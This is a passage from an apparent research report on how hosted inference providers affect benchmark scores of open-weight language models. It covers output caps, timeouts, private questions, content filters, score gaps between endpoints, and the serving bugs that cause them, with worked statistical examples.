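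An output cap does similar damage, because the scorer finds nothing to mark if the provider cuts the model off before its final answer. If the model would score $s$ without the cap, its reported score is $s - c$, where $c$ is the share of questions it would get right only in an answer longer than the cap. Databricks limits gpt-oss-120b to 25,000 output tokens, although Epoch AI found that the model needs more than 32,000 for a proper run of GPQA Diamond. If the model would score 80% without the cap, but 15% of the questions need more than 25,000 tokens and it would get 60% of those right, its score falls to 71%. Reasoning models are the most exposed, and they lose credit mainly on hard questions.

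A time limit caps the length of a model's output, and the cap depends on the provider's speed. Hugging Face's *Hub API* includes a sample listing for DeepSeek V4 Pro in which Novita produces about 25 tokens a second and Fireworks about 45. At those speeds, the default ten-minute timeout in Epoch AI's test allows about 14,800 tokens from Novita and 27,300 from Fireworks. A 20,000-token answer would therefore finish at Fireworks but time out at Novita, even if both run the model perfectly.

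Agents with a fixed budget can lose whole steps when a model responds slowly. On AgentLens, which gives every agent a fixed budget per task, the small DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 64.8 out of 100 and the larger V4 Pro scored 64.1. Flash ran more than twice as fast, and Podivilov and colleagues believe this let it finish more work. They also believe that some differences on their leaderboard "reflect serving conditions as much as model quality". Flash was also more willing to ignore instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison how many points it gained from its speed.

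### Documented exclusions

Kimi K2.6 came last on AgentLens with a score of 28.1, while the next lowest model scored 45.1. In 20 of its 21 reviewed sessions, the software could not parse at least one tool call, usually because the arguments had an extra layer of wrapping. When the arguments were formatted correctly, the agent used its tools successfully in almost every session.

Podivilov and colleagues blamed Kimi's malformed calls on a parsing fault on OpenRouter's side. They kept Kimi's score on the leaderboard with an asterisk, but left it out when they compared their results with public benchmarks. They don't report testing Kimi on another endpoint, so the model itself may have produced some of the malformed calls.

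Epstein had to exclude Gemma 4 31B as well as Qwen, because the provider rejected all 284 calls. Yet *ACTS* ran the same Gemma model through OpenRouter at about the same time, and *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese benchmark, ran the same Qwen model both locally and through a reseller, so both models were available to other evaluators. Epstein set unusually strict conditions for requests: a fixed answer format, no backup providers and no data collection by providers. Any of these could have limited the requests to an endpoint that didn't work, though Epstein does not identify the cause.

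Some studies exclude providers with low output caps but keep the model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, looked up every provider's output cap on OpenRouter and excluded those below its target of 32,000 tokens. This affected twelve models. It excluded a provider only if another offered the same model with a higher cap, so a model whose best provider fell short of the target was still tested, with a lower output limit. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, also accepted a lower limit where necessary. It allowed most models 32,768 output tokens but gave Muse Glimmer 30B only 16,384, because that was the provider's cap.

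Limits on context length exclude providers from long tasks. In Hugging Face's sample listing, DeepInfra accepts 65,536 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Novita and Fireworks accept more than a million. The 60-step agent task in the cost example ends with a history of 66,000 tokens, which slightly exceeds DeepInfra's limit.

Most published models have no provider, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. Hugging Face advertises access to "200+ models" through its providers. A forum reply to AyushAgarwal5840, in *How to check if a model is free to use*, put the number at more than 38,000, presumably because it included small models and variants. Even that is a small share of the well over a million models Hugging Face stores. Many of the rest are copies, experiments or compressed versions that few people would want to test. The gap matters for models in less common languages or specialist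 fields, which may be worth testing but attract too few paying customers to interest a provider.

These cases probably understate the problem. Researchers tend to report a model that failed halfway through a study, but they have little reason to mention one they never tried because no provider offered it.

### Private questions

A benchmark stops being a fair test once its questions enter a model's training data. Evaluators therefore keep some questions secret, but they have to send those questions to whoever runs the model. A provider may log prompts to detect abuse, and on some plans it may also train on them.

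Epstein kept 112 of the 142 AusClinBench questions private. On every call to a model through OpenRouter, the test software denied providers permission to collect data. Three Claude models ran through a subscription service that offers no such control. This setting depends on the provider honouring its policy, which the evaluator can't check from outside. The setting also reduces the number of endpoints the evaluator can use. OpenRouter's free plan doesn't include routing by data policy, so evaluators who can't afford a paid plan have less protection for their questions.

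Epoch AI says that the developer's own API often has weaker data security than other companies' services, so evaluators may avoid it for private benchmarks. Evaluators who avoid it can't use it as their natural reference point.

### Dangerous questions

Providers' terms commonly forbid customers from using a model to develop malware or weapons. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit has to ask it for one, and could lose their account. The provider may also run a content filter that blocks the question or the answer.

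A filter affects two kinds of test in opposite ways. In a test of dangerous capability, a blocked request looks like a failure and makes the model appear less capable. In a test of refusals, it looks like good behaviour. If the model itself refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests and the filter blocks a share $b$ of the others, the evaluator measures

$$r' = r + (1-r)\,b$$

If a model refuses 40% of requests and a filter catches half of the rest, the model appears to refuse 70%. That figure fairly describes the service, but someone who downloads the weights gets a model that refuses only 40%.

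Evaluators can separate a model's behaviour from the effects of a provider's filters by running the weights themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government talking points in 12% of its answers in Chinese on one set of questions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the weights ran locally, so the behaviour appears to come from the model and not from a filter around it.

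A self-hosted test is only a starting point for assessing a model's safety. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI says that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist ordinary attempts to trick the model.

### Work inside the model

Some research has to read or change a model's internal values while it runs. An ordinary hosted endpoint returns text but does not expose those values. Dai and Fan (2026) used both internal and text-only access in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. In a test that needed only a prompt and a reply, they asked 205 models, including closed ones, to count identical items in a sequence, and recorded the length at which each model lost count.

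They then tested whether models that gave the wrong answer still held the correct count internally. They trained simple readouts on the models' internal states at four depths, and edited those states to see whether the answers changed. Early layers still carried a signal of the count after the answers had gone wrong. They could do this work on only six of the models, all open-weight with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

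### How government and non-profit evaluators get access

For its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the weights on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 GPUs with the developer's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty setup, then ran nine benchmarks, two of which had non-public questions.

Because CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own deployment, it could use tests that it would not want a provider to see. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's wider set. It scored 44% on PortBench, a private software test, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The private tests also covered different skills from the public ones, so secrecy is not the only possible explanation for the larger gap. Even with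 its own deployment, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not explain. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The agencies published their results on July 23.

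The evaluators' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, scored 24%. If each task were passed or failed, the standard error on Kimi K3's score would be about seven points, nearly as large as the eight-point gap between the models. Kimi K3 also ranked higher in a separate test, a simulated attack on a company network, where it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11.

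Epoch AI, which relies mainly on philanthropic funding, uses hosted access much more. It runs its own tests with Inspect and publishes those results only for models it can run itself. For an open-weight model, it says it tries one outside provider after another until one reproduces a known score. It calls this "laborious and costly" and one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long. CAISI also checked its setup against a known score, but it could correct that setup itself if the score was wrong, while Epoch AI can only switch providers or ask for a fix.

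### Are providers gatekeepers?

Because the weights are public, a provider that refuses a customer cannot prevent the evaluation. Popular models have many other hosts, and renting GPUs for the GPQA example cost only \$44. None of the quotas described here singles out evaluators, and the providers present them as ways to share capacity. A \$10 purchase from OpenRouter cuts the agent benchmark from 500 days to 25.

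Per-token pricing also lets people run tests they could not otherwise attempt. Dai and Fan, two researchers in an electrical engineering department, measured 205 models. Without hosted access, they would have had to find hardware for every open-weight model, load it and check that it worked. *ACTS* and AusClinBench would also have been much harder to run. Providers have clearly increased the number of independent tests, and of people who can run them, beyond what would be possible if every evaluator had to self-host.

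Evaluators can download an open-weight model but may not have the hardware to run it, especially if it is as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed. For those without the hardware, a provider's output cap or data policy determines whether they can run a particular test. They can switch providers, but all the available ones may have the same limit, and a less popular model may have only one host or none.

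Once a model's weights are published, hosted providers mostly influence which tests are easy to run, since an evaluator can avoid their limits by self-hosting. Self-hosting takes engineering time, which CAISI can spare but a doctor writing a benchmark of clinical rules probably can't. The developer is more of a gatekeeper in the days between a model's release and the publication of its weights. Even two governments had to work within Moonshot's hosting setup during that period.

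## How far do scores for the same model differ between providers?

An open-weight model's score depends partly on which provider hosts it. Since August 2025, several groups have measured this by sending the same questions to many providers of one model. Most providers score within a few points of each other, but a minority score far lower, sometimes because their endpoints return no answer. A provider that does badly with one model may do well with another.

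### How much difference does chance make?

Two identical endpoints would rarely get the same score, because the serving engine draws tokens at random. One run of GPQA Diamond at 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the earlier example, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.0 points. By the usual 95% standard, a gap would have to exceed 7.9 points (1.96 standard errors) to be unlikely to arise by chance.

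That threshold is too strict when both endpoints answer the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out. With $n$ questions, $R$ runs at each provider and a variance of $W$ between repeated answers, the threshold becomes

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2W}{nR}}$$

With the variances from the earlier example (0.10 between questions and 0.06 between repeated answers), the thresholds on GPQA Diamond are:

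| Runs per provider | Different questions | Same questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 4 | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 6.3 points | 1.2 points |

The exact thresholds depend on how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

They also apply only to two providers chosen in advance. The highest and lowest scores in a large group will differ by more. If thirty identical endpoints each ran the test once, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about seven points apart.

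### The first widely noticed case

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared providers of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released that month. Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, 32 times at each provider with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025) listed the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six providers reached 93.3%, as did a copy running on vLLM. Parasail scored 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

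CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so its score arguably belongs to a different model. Without CompactifAI, the range is 13 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail's median was one problem below the leaders and Azure's was four. The 32 runs gave 960 answers per provider, so a gap of more than about three points in the average score is unlikely to be chance. Parasail's shortfall is close to that limit, and a median can change by a whole problem when the average barely changes.

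A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had scored lower because an old version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran every request at medium. By August 20, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%. Google Vertex, new to the chart, scored 83.3%, and Amazon fell to 80.0%.

The firm also ran GPQA Diamond and IFBench, a test of following instructions. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's service trailed the top provider by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, 10 on AIME and 4.9 on IFBench. With 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a gap of 6.3 points is well beyond what chance would explain. But a different provider led each test, and comparing Amazon with each leader slightly exaggerates its shortfall, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. None of the three benchmarks tested tool calls, which were a common source of problems in later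 comparisons.

### Failed requests or worse answers?

Epoch AI later also tested gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It ran GPQA Diamond four times at each provider and counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the results for GLM-4.6 at 15 providers. The model scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks' own API, but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

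A gap of more than 40 points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean that Mancer and AtlasCloud were running a much less capable model. Epoch AI recorded these problems:

| Problem | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off responses, although the token limit had not been reached | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
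| Lower output limits than advertised | SiliconFlow, FriendliAI, Cerebras |
| Output limits too low for the test, so Epoch AI dropped the provider | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for gpt-oss-120b |
| Reasoning effort not passed on correctly by OpenRouter | Amazon Bedrock, for gpt-oss-120b |

A few responses also timed out, and a few models got stuck repeating themselves until they hit the token limit.

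Most of these problems leave the scorer with no answer to mark. Mancer and AtlasCloud both returned empty or cut-off responses, and Mancer also returned rate-limit errors. The multiple-choice format is further evidence that missing answers caused most of the gap. A model that can answer a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest scores $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 80% therefore implies that $k$ is 73%, and a score of 40% implies that it is only 20%. For wrong answers alone to explain the gap, a provider would have had to cut $k$ by nearly three-quarters. Losing half of the replies would have the same effect on the score.

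Fireworks was among the best providers of GLM-4.6 through its own API, but requests sent through OpenRouter met rate-limit errors and empty responses. Fireworks was presumably serving the same model both ways, so the problem lay in the connection or in the limits on it.

An evaluator who knows how many requests failed can divide a gap into two parts. Let $s$ be the score at a good provider, $s'$ the score at a poor one, $e$ the share of requests that failed at the poor one and $a$ its accuracy on the questions it did answer. Then

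$$s - s' = e\,s + (1-e)(s-a)$$

where the first term is the loss from failed requests and the second is the loss from worse answers. Suppose a good provider scores 80% and a poor one scores 60% with a fifth of its requests failing. The poor provider gets 75% of the answered questions right, so failures account for 16 of the 20 missing points and worse answers for four. If the failures fall mostly on hard questions, $a$ is too flattering and the second term is too small.

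Some of the differences in Epoch AI's study did come from the model's behaviour. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the reasoning setting wasn't passed on correctly. This fault is harder to notice than an empty reply because every answer looks complete.

Epoch AI also found that providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, which it attributes to launch bugs that providers fix over time. That is plausible, but rate limits caused much of the trouble with GLM-4.6, and high demand for a new model could lead to rate limits without any bug.

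Small score differences between providers in the study deserve less attention. When Epoch AI varied only the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing anything. The study also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench Retail, a customer-service test, with the same provider serving both the agent and the simulated customer, so a fault at the provider could disrupt either side of the conversation, and the score alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

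### Thirty-two providers of one model

OpenRouter runs two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and τ²-Bench Airline, on the endpoints that serve its customers. In τ²-Bench Airline, the model acts as an airline support agent, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to search flights, change bookings and issue refunds. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* explains that the company chose this test to show differences between providers rather than between models. OpenRouter also uses the results to route requests that involve tools.

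Moustafa published the scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 as they stood on September 7, 2026, averaged over 32 days. The chart covered 32 providers, including DeepSeek:

| Provider | GPQA Diamond | τ²-Bench Airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek (first-party API) | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Median of all 32 | 87.9% | 74.9% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
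| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, 28 of the 32 providers scored between 84.1% and 90.2%. The other four were at least twelve points below the median, which is about five standard errors even if each provider ran the test only once. Sail Research had the second-lowest GPQA Diamond score but an ordinary tool-calling score, so an evaluator who checked only one of the two tests could easily miss a fault that affects the other.

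The spread among the 28 better providers is harder to interpret because the chart gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. For a model that scores about 88%, 28 identical endpoints with one run each would typically spread over nearly six points by chance, which is about the spread in the chart. With one run a day for 32 days, they would spread over only about one point. OpenRouter says it runs the tool-calling test continuously, so many of the smaller differences may be real. DeepSeek's 6.4-point lead over the median in tool calling is uncertain for the same reason. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so a single run could easily produce that lead by chance, but an average over many runs probably wouldn't.

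Moustafa's charts for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, rank the providers quite differently. DigitalOcean scored 89.6% on GPQA Diamond, the second-highest of 23 providers. Z.ai, the model's developer, scored 87.0% on GPQA Diamond and 73.2% on the airline test, where only one of the 17 charted providers did worse. Wafer scored highest on both tests, with 90.2% and 80.0%. Sail Research again did badly on GPQA Diamond, with 50.7%. A provider's score with one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will score with another, and the developer's own API doesn't always score highest.

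### Measuring against a reference copy

Ranking providers against each other doesn't show how well the model should score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each endpoint with the firm's own reference deployment of the published weights. The firm follows the developer's recommended settings, uses the highest recommended precision and publishes the commands it used to start the server. The current version has three tests:

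| Test | What the model has to do | Questions | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL v4-500 | Call tools correctly, or recognise when not to | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Answer hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reason across several long documents, about 100,000 tokens in all | 25 | 25 |

If an endpoint scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ on these tests and the reference scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the index is

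$$I = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{s_1}{r_1}+\frac{s_2}{r_2}+\frac{s_3}{r_3}\right)$$

A result of 100% means the endpoint matches the reference overall. Both answer the same questions, so Artificial Analysis can calculate a 95% confidence interval from the variation between repeats at each. It reports a significant difference only if the interval excludes 100%. The interval doesn't show how an endpoint would do on other questions, and 25 long-document questions are a narrow sample. The tool-calling test also has only three repeats. With three values, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large sample, so the test could miss a modest loss.

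An average of three tests can also hide a serious fault in one of them. In the first results, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. That is 59% of the reference score, but an endpoint with this result would still have an index of 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests. Similarly, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the strictest output limits scored half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator planning an agent benchmark should look at the tool-calling score separately.

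The table below draws on Artificial Analysis' *API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* pages for gpt-oss-120b (High), GLM-5.3 (Max) and Kimi K3 (Max). The latest results date from late November 2026.

| Model | Endpoints scored | At 95% or above | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 10 | 78% | 104% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 | 22 | 67% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 11 | 95% | 101% |

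Of the 51 endpoints, 43 reached at least 95% of the reference score. The lowest scores for gpt-oss-120b came from large companies, with Google Vertex at 78% and Together AI at 81%. Three endpoints for GLM-5.3 scored 77%, 73% and 67%, while all others for that model scored at least 95%.

Price was a poor guide to accuracy here too. The cheapest endpoint for GLM-5.3 cost \$0.45 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index and scored 96% for accuracy. It belongs to Multiverse Computing, the company behind CompactifAI. The most expensive cost \$34.52 per task and had the lowest accuracy score, 67%.

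An endpoint can't reproduce the published weights more faithfully than a perfect reference, so scores above 100% give a rough idea of the error in the index. In August, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* gave nine endpoints scores from 97% to 107%, with DeepSeek's own the highest. Either the measurements were off by several points, or DeepSeek's settings suited the tests better than the reference's settings did.

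Every endpoint is compared with the same reference run, so an error in that run shifts all the scores together. All 25 scores for GLM-5.3 were below 100%. If the 22 good endpoints were identical to the reference and only their own results varied by chance, about half of them should have scored above 100%. Either the reference run scored slightly high by chance or a small loss shared by most providers could explain the pattern.

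The results for gpt-oss-120b may have shifted in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* shows the scores from August, when the lowest was Cloudflare's 70%. Of the twelve endpoints listed in both August and November, eleven improved, and the average gain was nearly three points. Some providers may have fixed faults, but Artificial Analysis had also corrected two answers in the long-document test and increased its repeats from 10 to 25, so the endpoints themselves may have changed less than their scores did.

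The index mainly measures answer quality, and a separate column gives each endpoint's error rate in speed tests. For gpt-oss-120b, DeepInfra had an accuracy score of 98%, but 31.6% of its requests in the speed tests failed. An evaluator who had the same error rate, didn't retry and counted failures as wrong would record a score of about 67% instead of 98%. Both scores would be correct, but only the 98% describes how well the endpoint runs the model.

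### Compared with the gaps between models

Differences between providers can be larger than the differences people use to rank models. In CAISI's tests on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.6 91%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 90% and GPT-5.4 mini 87%, a range of nine points. On OpenRouter's board, scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash spanned six points among the 28 better providers, and the lowest provider scored nearly 20 points below DeepSeek's own API. These figures aren't directly comparable with CAISI's, which came from a different test setup and cover V4 Pro rather than V4 Flash. Still, a difference of a few points between providers would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

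The gaps between models are a little wider on overall leaderboards. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives 50 points to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 51 to both GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 57 to Kimi K3. If an endpoint's accuracy loss reduced the index score in proportion, Kimi K3 would fall to about 54 at 95% accuracy and still lead the other three. V4 Flash would fall to 47.5 at 95%, and at 78% it would score 39, below the 40 its preview version scored in April. Real losses probably wouldn't be proportional, because a fault in tool calling, for example, would affect some of the nine tests much more than others.

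Provider faults usually lower a score, and they mainly affect open-weight models, because the developers of closed models usually run their own services. Comparing hosted open models with closed ones can therefore make the open models look weaker than they are. Even a router's leaderboard can mix providers. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* uses default routing for a model's headline score where possible and a representative provider otherwise.

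In agent benchmarks, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions can affect a score more than the provider does. Epoch AI reports that switching this software changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those changes are larger than the differences between most providers in the other comparisons, but smaller than the score drops at the worst endpoints. Evaluators can at least use the same agent software for every model.

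### Refusals and other safety scores

None of these comparisons measured how often a model refuses harmful requests at different providers, and no published study seems to have done so systematically. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, tests how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But it compares models, and the firm's index of endpoints includes no safety test.

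The closest available evidence comes from ndurner, who ran security tests on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. Scores sometimes differed by ten points or more between a consumer graphics card running Hugging Face's Transformers software and a data-centre GPU running vLLM. Both the hardware and the software differed, so it is unclear which caused the gap. Neither setup used a hosted provider. ndurner mentions inconsistencies in early tests through OpenRouter but gives no figures. At most, this suggests that how someone runs a model can affect its scores on such tests.

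It is also harder to predict which way scores will be biased in a safety test than in a capability test. An empty response lowers a score on GPQA Diamond, but a scorer that checks only for harmful content would count it as safe. An unreliable endpoint could therefore make a model look more cautious, just as a provider's content filter can.

A basic study could send 300 harmful requests to each of 30 providers. At 500 tokens per answer, this would produce 4.5 million output tokens and cost about \$11 at the average price used earlier. If the model refused 90% of the requests, the standard error of the difference between two providers would be at most 2.4 points, so a ten-point gap would be easy to detect. Providers' rules against harmful requests are probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

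## Why does the same model behave differently on different endpoints?

Two endpoints can run identical weights and still give different answers because their software differs. A provider may also store the weights in fewer bits, but the best-documented faults came from bugs and from default settings that nobody had checked. The results of the arithmetic can also depend on how busy the server is, which adds some noise.

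### Settings that have no effect

OpenAI's gpt-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort. A line in the prompt sets the level, and the serving engine has to include the requested level in that line. Azure scored low on AIME 2025 because it used an old version of vLLM that didn't do this, and fixing the problem raised the score by 13 points. The Microsoft engineer Willison quotes said the fix reached every server running the model.

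When a provider ignores the reasoning-effort setting, its answers still look complete, so the best clue is the number of reasoning tokens, which should rise with the effort level. In September 2026, Moustafa compared these counts across 23 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, pinning each one and sending the same prompt three times at each of low, high and maximum effort. Most providers respected the setting, and the exceptions were DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice. Three calls per level is a small sample, since reasoning length varies even when the setting stays the same.

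An endpoint that ignores the setting won't necessarily score badly. On OpenRouter's board that day, GMICloud was only 1.2 points behind DeepSeek's own API on GPQA Diamond, while DigitalOcean was 15 points behind. The effect presumably depends on which effort level the endpoint always uses.

Leaving out the reasoning setting is risky too, because providers have different defaults. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent simple one-word questions to 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model reasoned on at least 99% of calls at eleven endpoints, on 38% at one and on none at three. It might still reason about harder questions at some of these endpoints. But an evaluator who accepts the defaults could compare results with reasoning from one provider to results without it from another.

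Some endpoints also add text the evaluator didn't send. Parikh compared how many input tokens each provider billed for the same message, and 19 of 95 endpoints billed more than was usual for their model. Two DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints billed 79 extra tokens, which could come from a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) or a different chat template. One Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 extra tokens, but only one extra when Parikh supplied a system prompt. This suggests that Parikh's prompt replaced the provider's default one.

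A hidden prompt can change a model's wording a great deal. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models they ran themselves, then applied two existing tests for detecting a swapped model. One test wrongly flagged the genuine model 67% of the time, and the other did so 53% of the time. The paper did not measure how much hidden prompts change benchmark scores.

### How Kimi K2 lost its tool calls

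The chat template and the parser cause much of the trouble with tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2 on vLLM, using Moonshot AI's own set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's API had made 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, with no formatting errors, while the engineer's copy made 218. In 3,705 cases the copy ended with ordinary text and no tool call, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that the model was bad at deciding when to use tools.

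The first bug left out the marker that should end the prompt and open the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker only if the engine passes a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the options that a template function declares, and Kimi's function accepted this one without declaring it. vLLM therefore dropped the option without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer found the fault by building the full prompt outside vLLM and sending it through a lower-level interface, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the option in its published files.

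The second bug affected conversations that already contained a tool call. A tool-call turn often has no ordinary text, so its text field is empty. vLLM converted the empty field into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets, which disrupted the model's output. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

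The third bug was in the parser. Kimi labels each tool call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2", and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop. The model sometimes wrote "search:2" instead, often when the conversation already contained identifiers in that style. Without a full stop, the parser failed and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model. The engineer recommended that other providers do the same, and proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

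| | Tool calls attempted | Failed the format check | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

In the text, the engineer gives the final number of valid calls as 971, not 1,007, and does not explain the difference. The number more than quadrupled by either count.

Nearly a quarter of the calls still failed after the fixes. In some of them, the model called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with the Enforcer, a component that limits the model to tokens that spell out an available tool. Moonshot's perfect record is therefore partly due to software that it didn't publish with the weights. Someone who downloads Kimi K2 and runs it correctly may get more failed calls than Moonshot's customers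 do, and evaluators can't see that difference in a score from the official API.

Engines also differ in whether they accept a request with tools. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, but llama.cpp ran the same weights. By default, vLLM refused the request for both models they tried, while SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as text.

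Tang and Zheng's test software recorded each rejection as an ordinary message from the model, so a simple analysis would give Phi-3 and Gemma-3 a score of 0% on requests they never received. When they described the tools in the prompt instead, all of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3's turns were valid calls, compared with 38% of Phi-3's. These figures come from only eight attempts per model. The same change lowered Llama-3.2's rate of valid calls from 60% to 44%, because that model supports the standard method.

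### Images that don't reach the model

An endpoint can also lose part of the input. In Moustafa's image test, two hosts of MiniMax M3, Venice and Together, answered that there was no image. The fault was harder to spot with Qwen3.5 122B. DeepInfra's endpoint misread a letter K, called a solid red image blue, and described the word "umbrella" as "funny". Four other hosts of that model got all three right. DeepInfra's endpoint may have received a damaged image or none at all, and the answers don't show which.

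When a model can't see an image, a confident wrong answer is more dangerous for a benchmark than an admission that the image is missing. On four-option questions, the model would still score about 25% by guessing, and more if the wording gives away some answers, so it would look like a model with weak vision. Comparing several hosts helps to distinguish missing images from weak vision. MiniMax M3 got the colour wrong on every host, including MiniMax's own service, so that mistake probably came from the model.

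### Wrong sampling settings

Moonshot AI received many reports of odd benchmark scores after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. It attributed a significant portion of them to the wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how the engine picks each token. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. A top-p of 0.95 limits the engine to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%, which leaves out the least likely ones.

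Evaluators can cause this problem themselves. Many set the temperature to zero to make their results repeatable, but some reasoning models then get stuck repeating the same text. This would show up in the results as very long answers that hit the output limit. Moonshot doesn't say how much the wrong settings lower scores, and it can enforce the right ones only on its own API. Other hosts of the same weights may accept any temperature or apply their own default.

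Moonshot's API also checks that the evaluator's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. Without that reasoning, an agent has to continue without its plan, and it might repeat work or change direction halfway through a task.

### Five engines with the same weights

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested how much the engine matters when everything else stays the same. The researchers ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers software as the reference. All runs used the same type of GPU, 16-bit weights and a temperature of zero. The engines handled one request at a time, and the researchers applied the chat template themselves.

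The comparison used four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. For each model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst scores across the six programs ranged from 0.1 to 16.6 points, with a median of about 3.3. The largest gap was on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, which scored 78.5% on the reference and 61.9% on Ollama.

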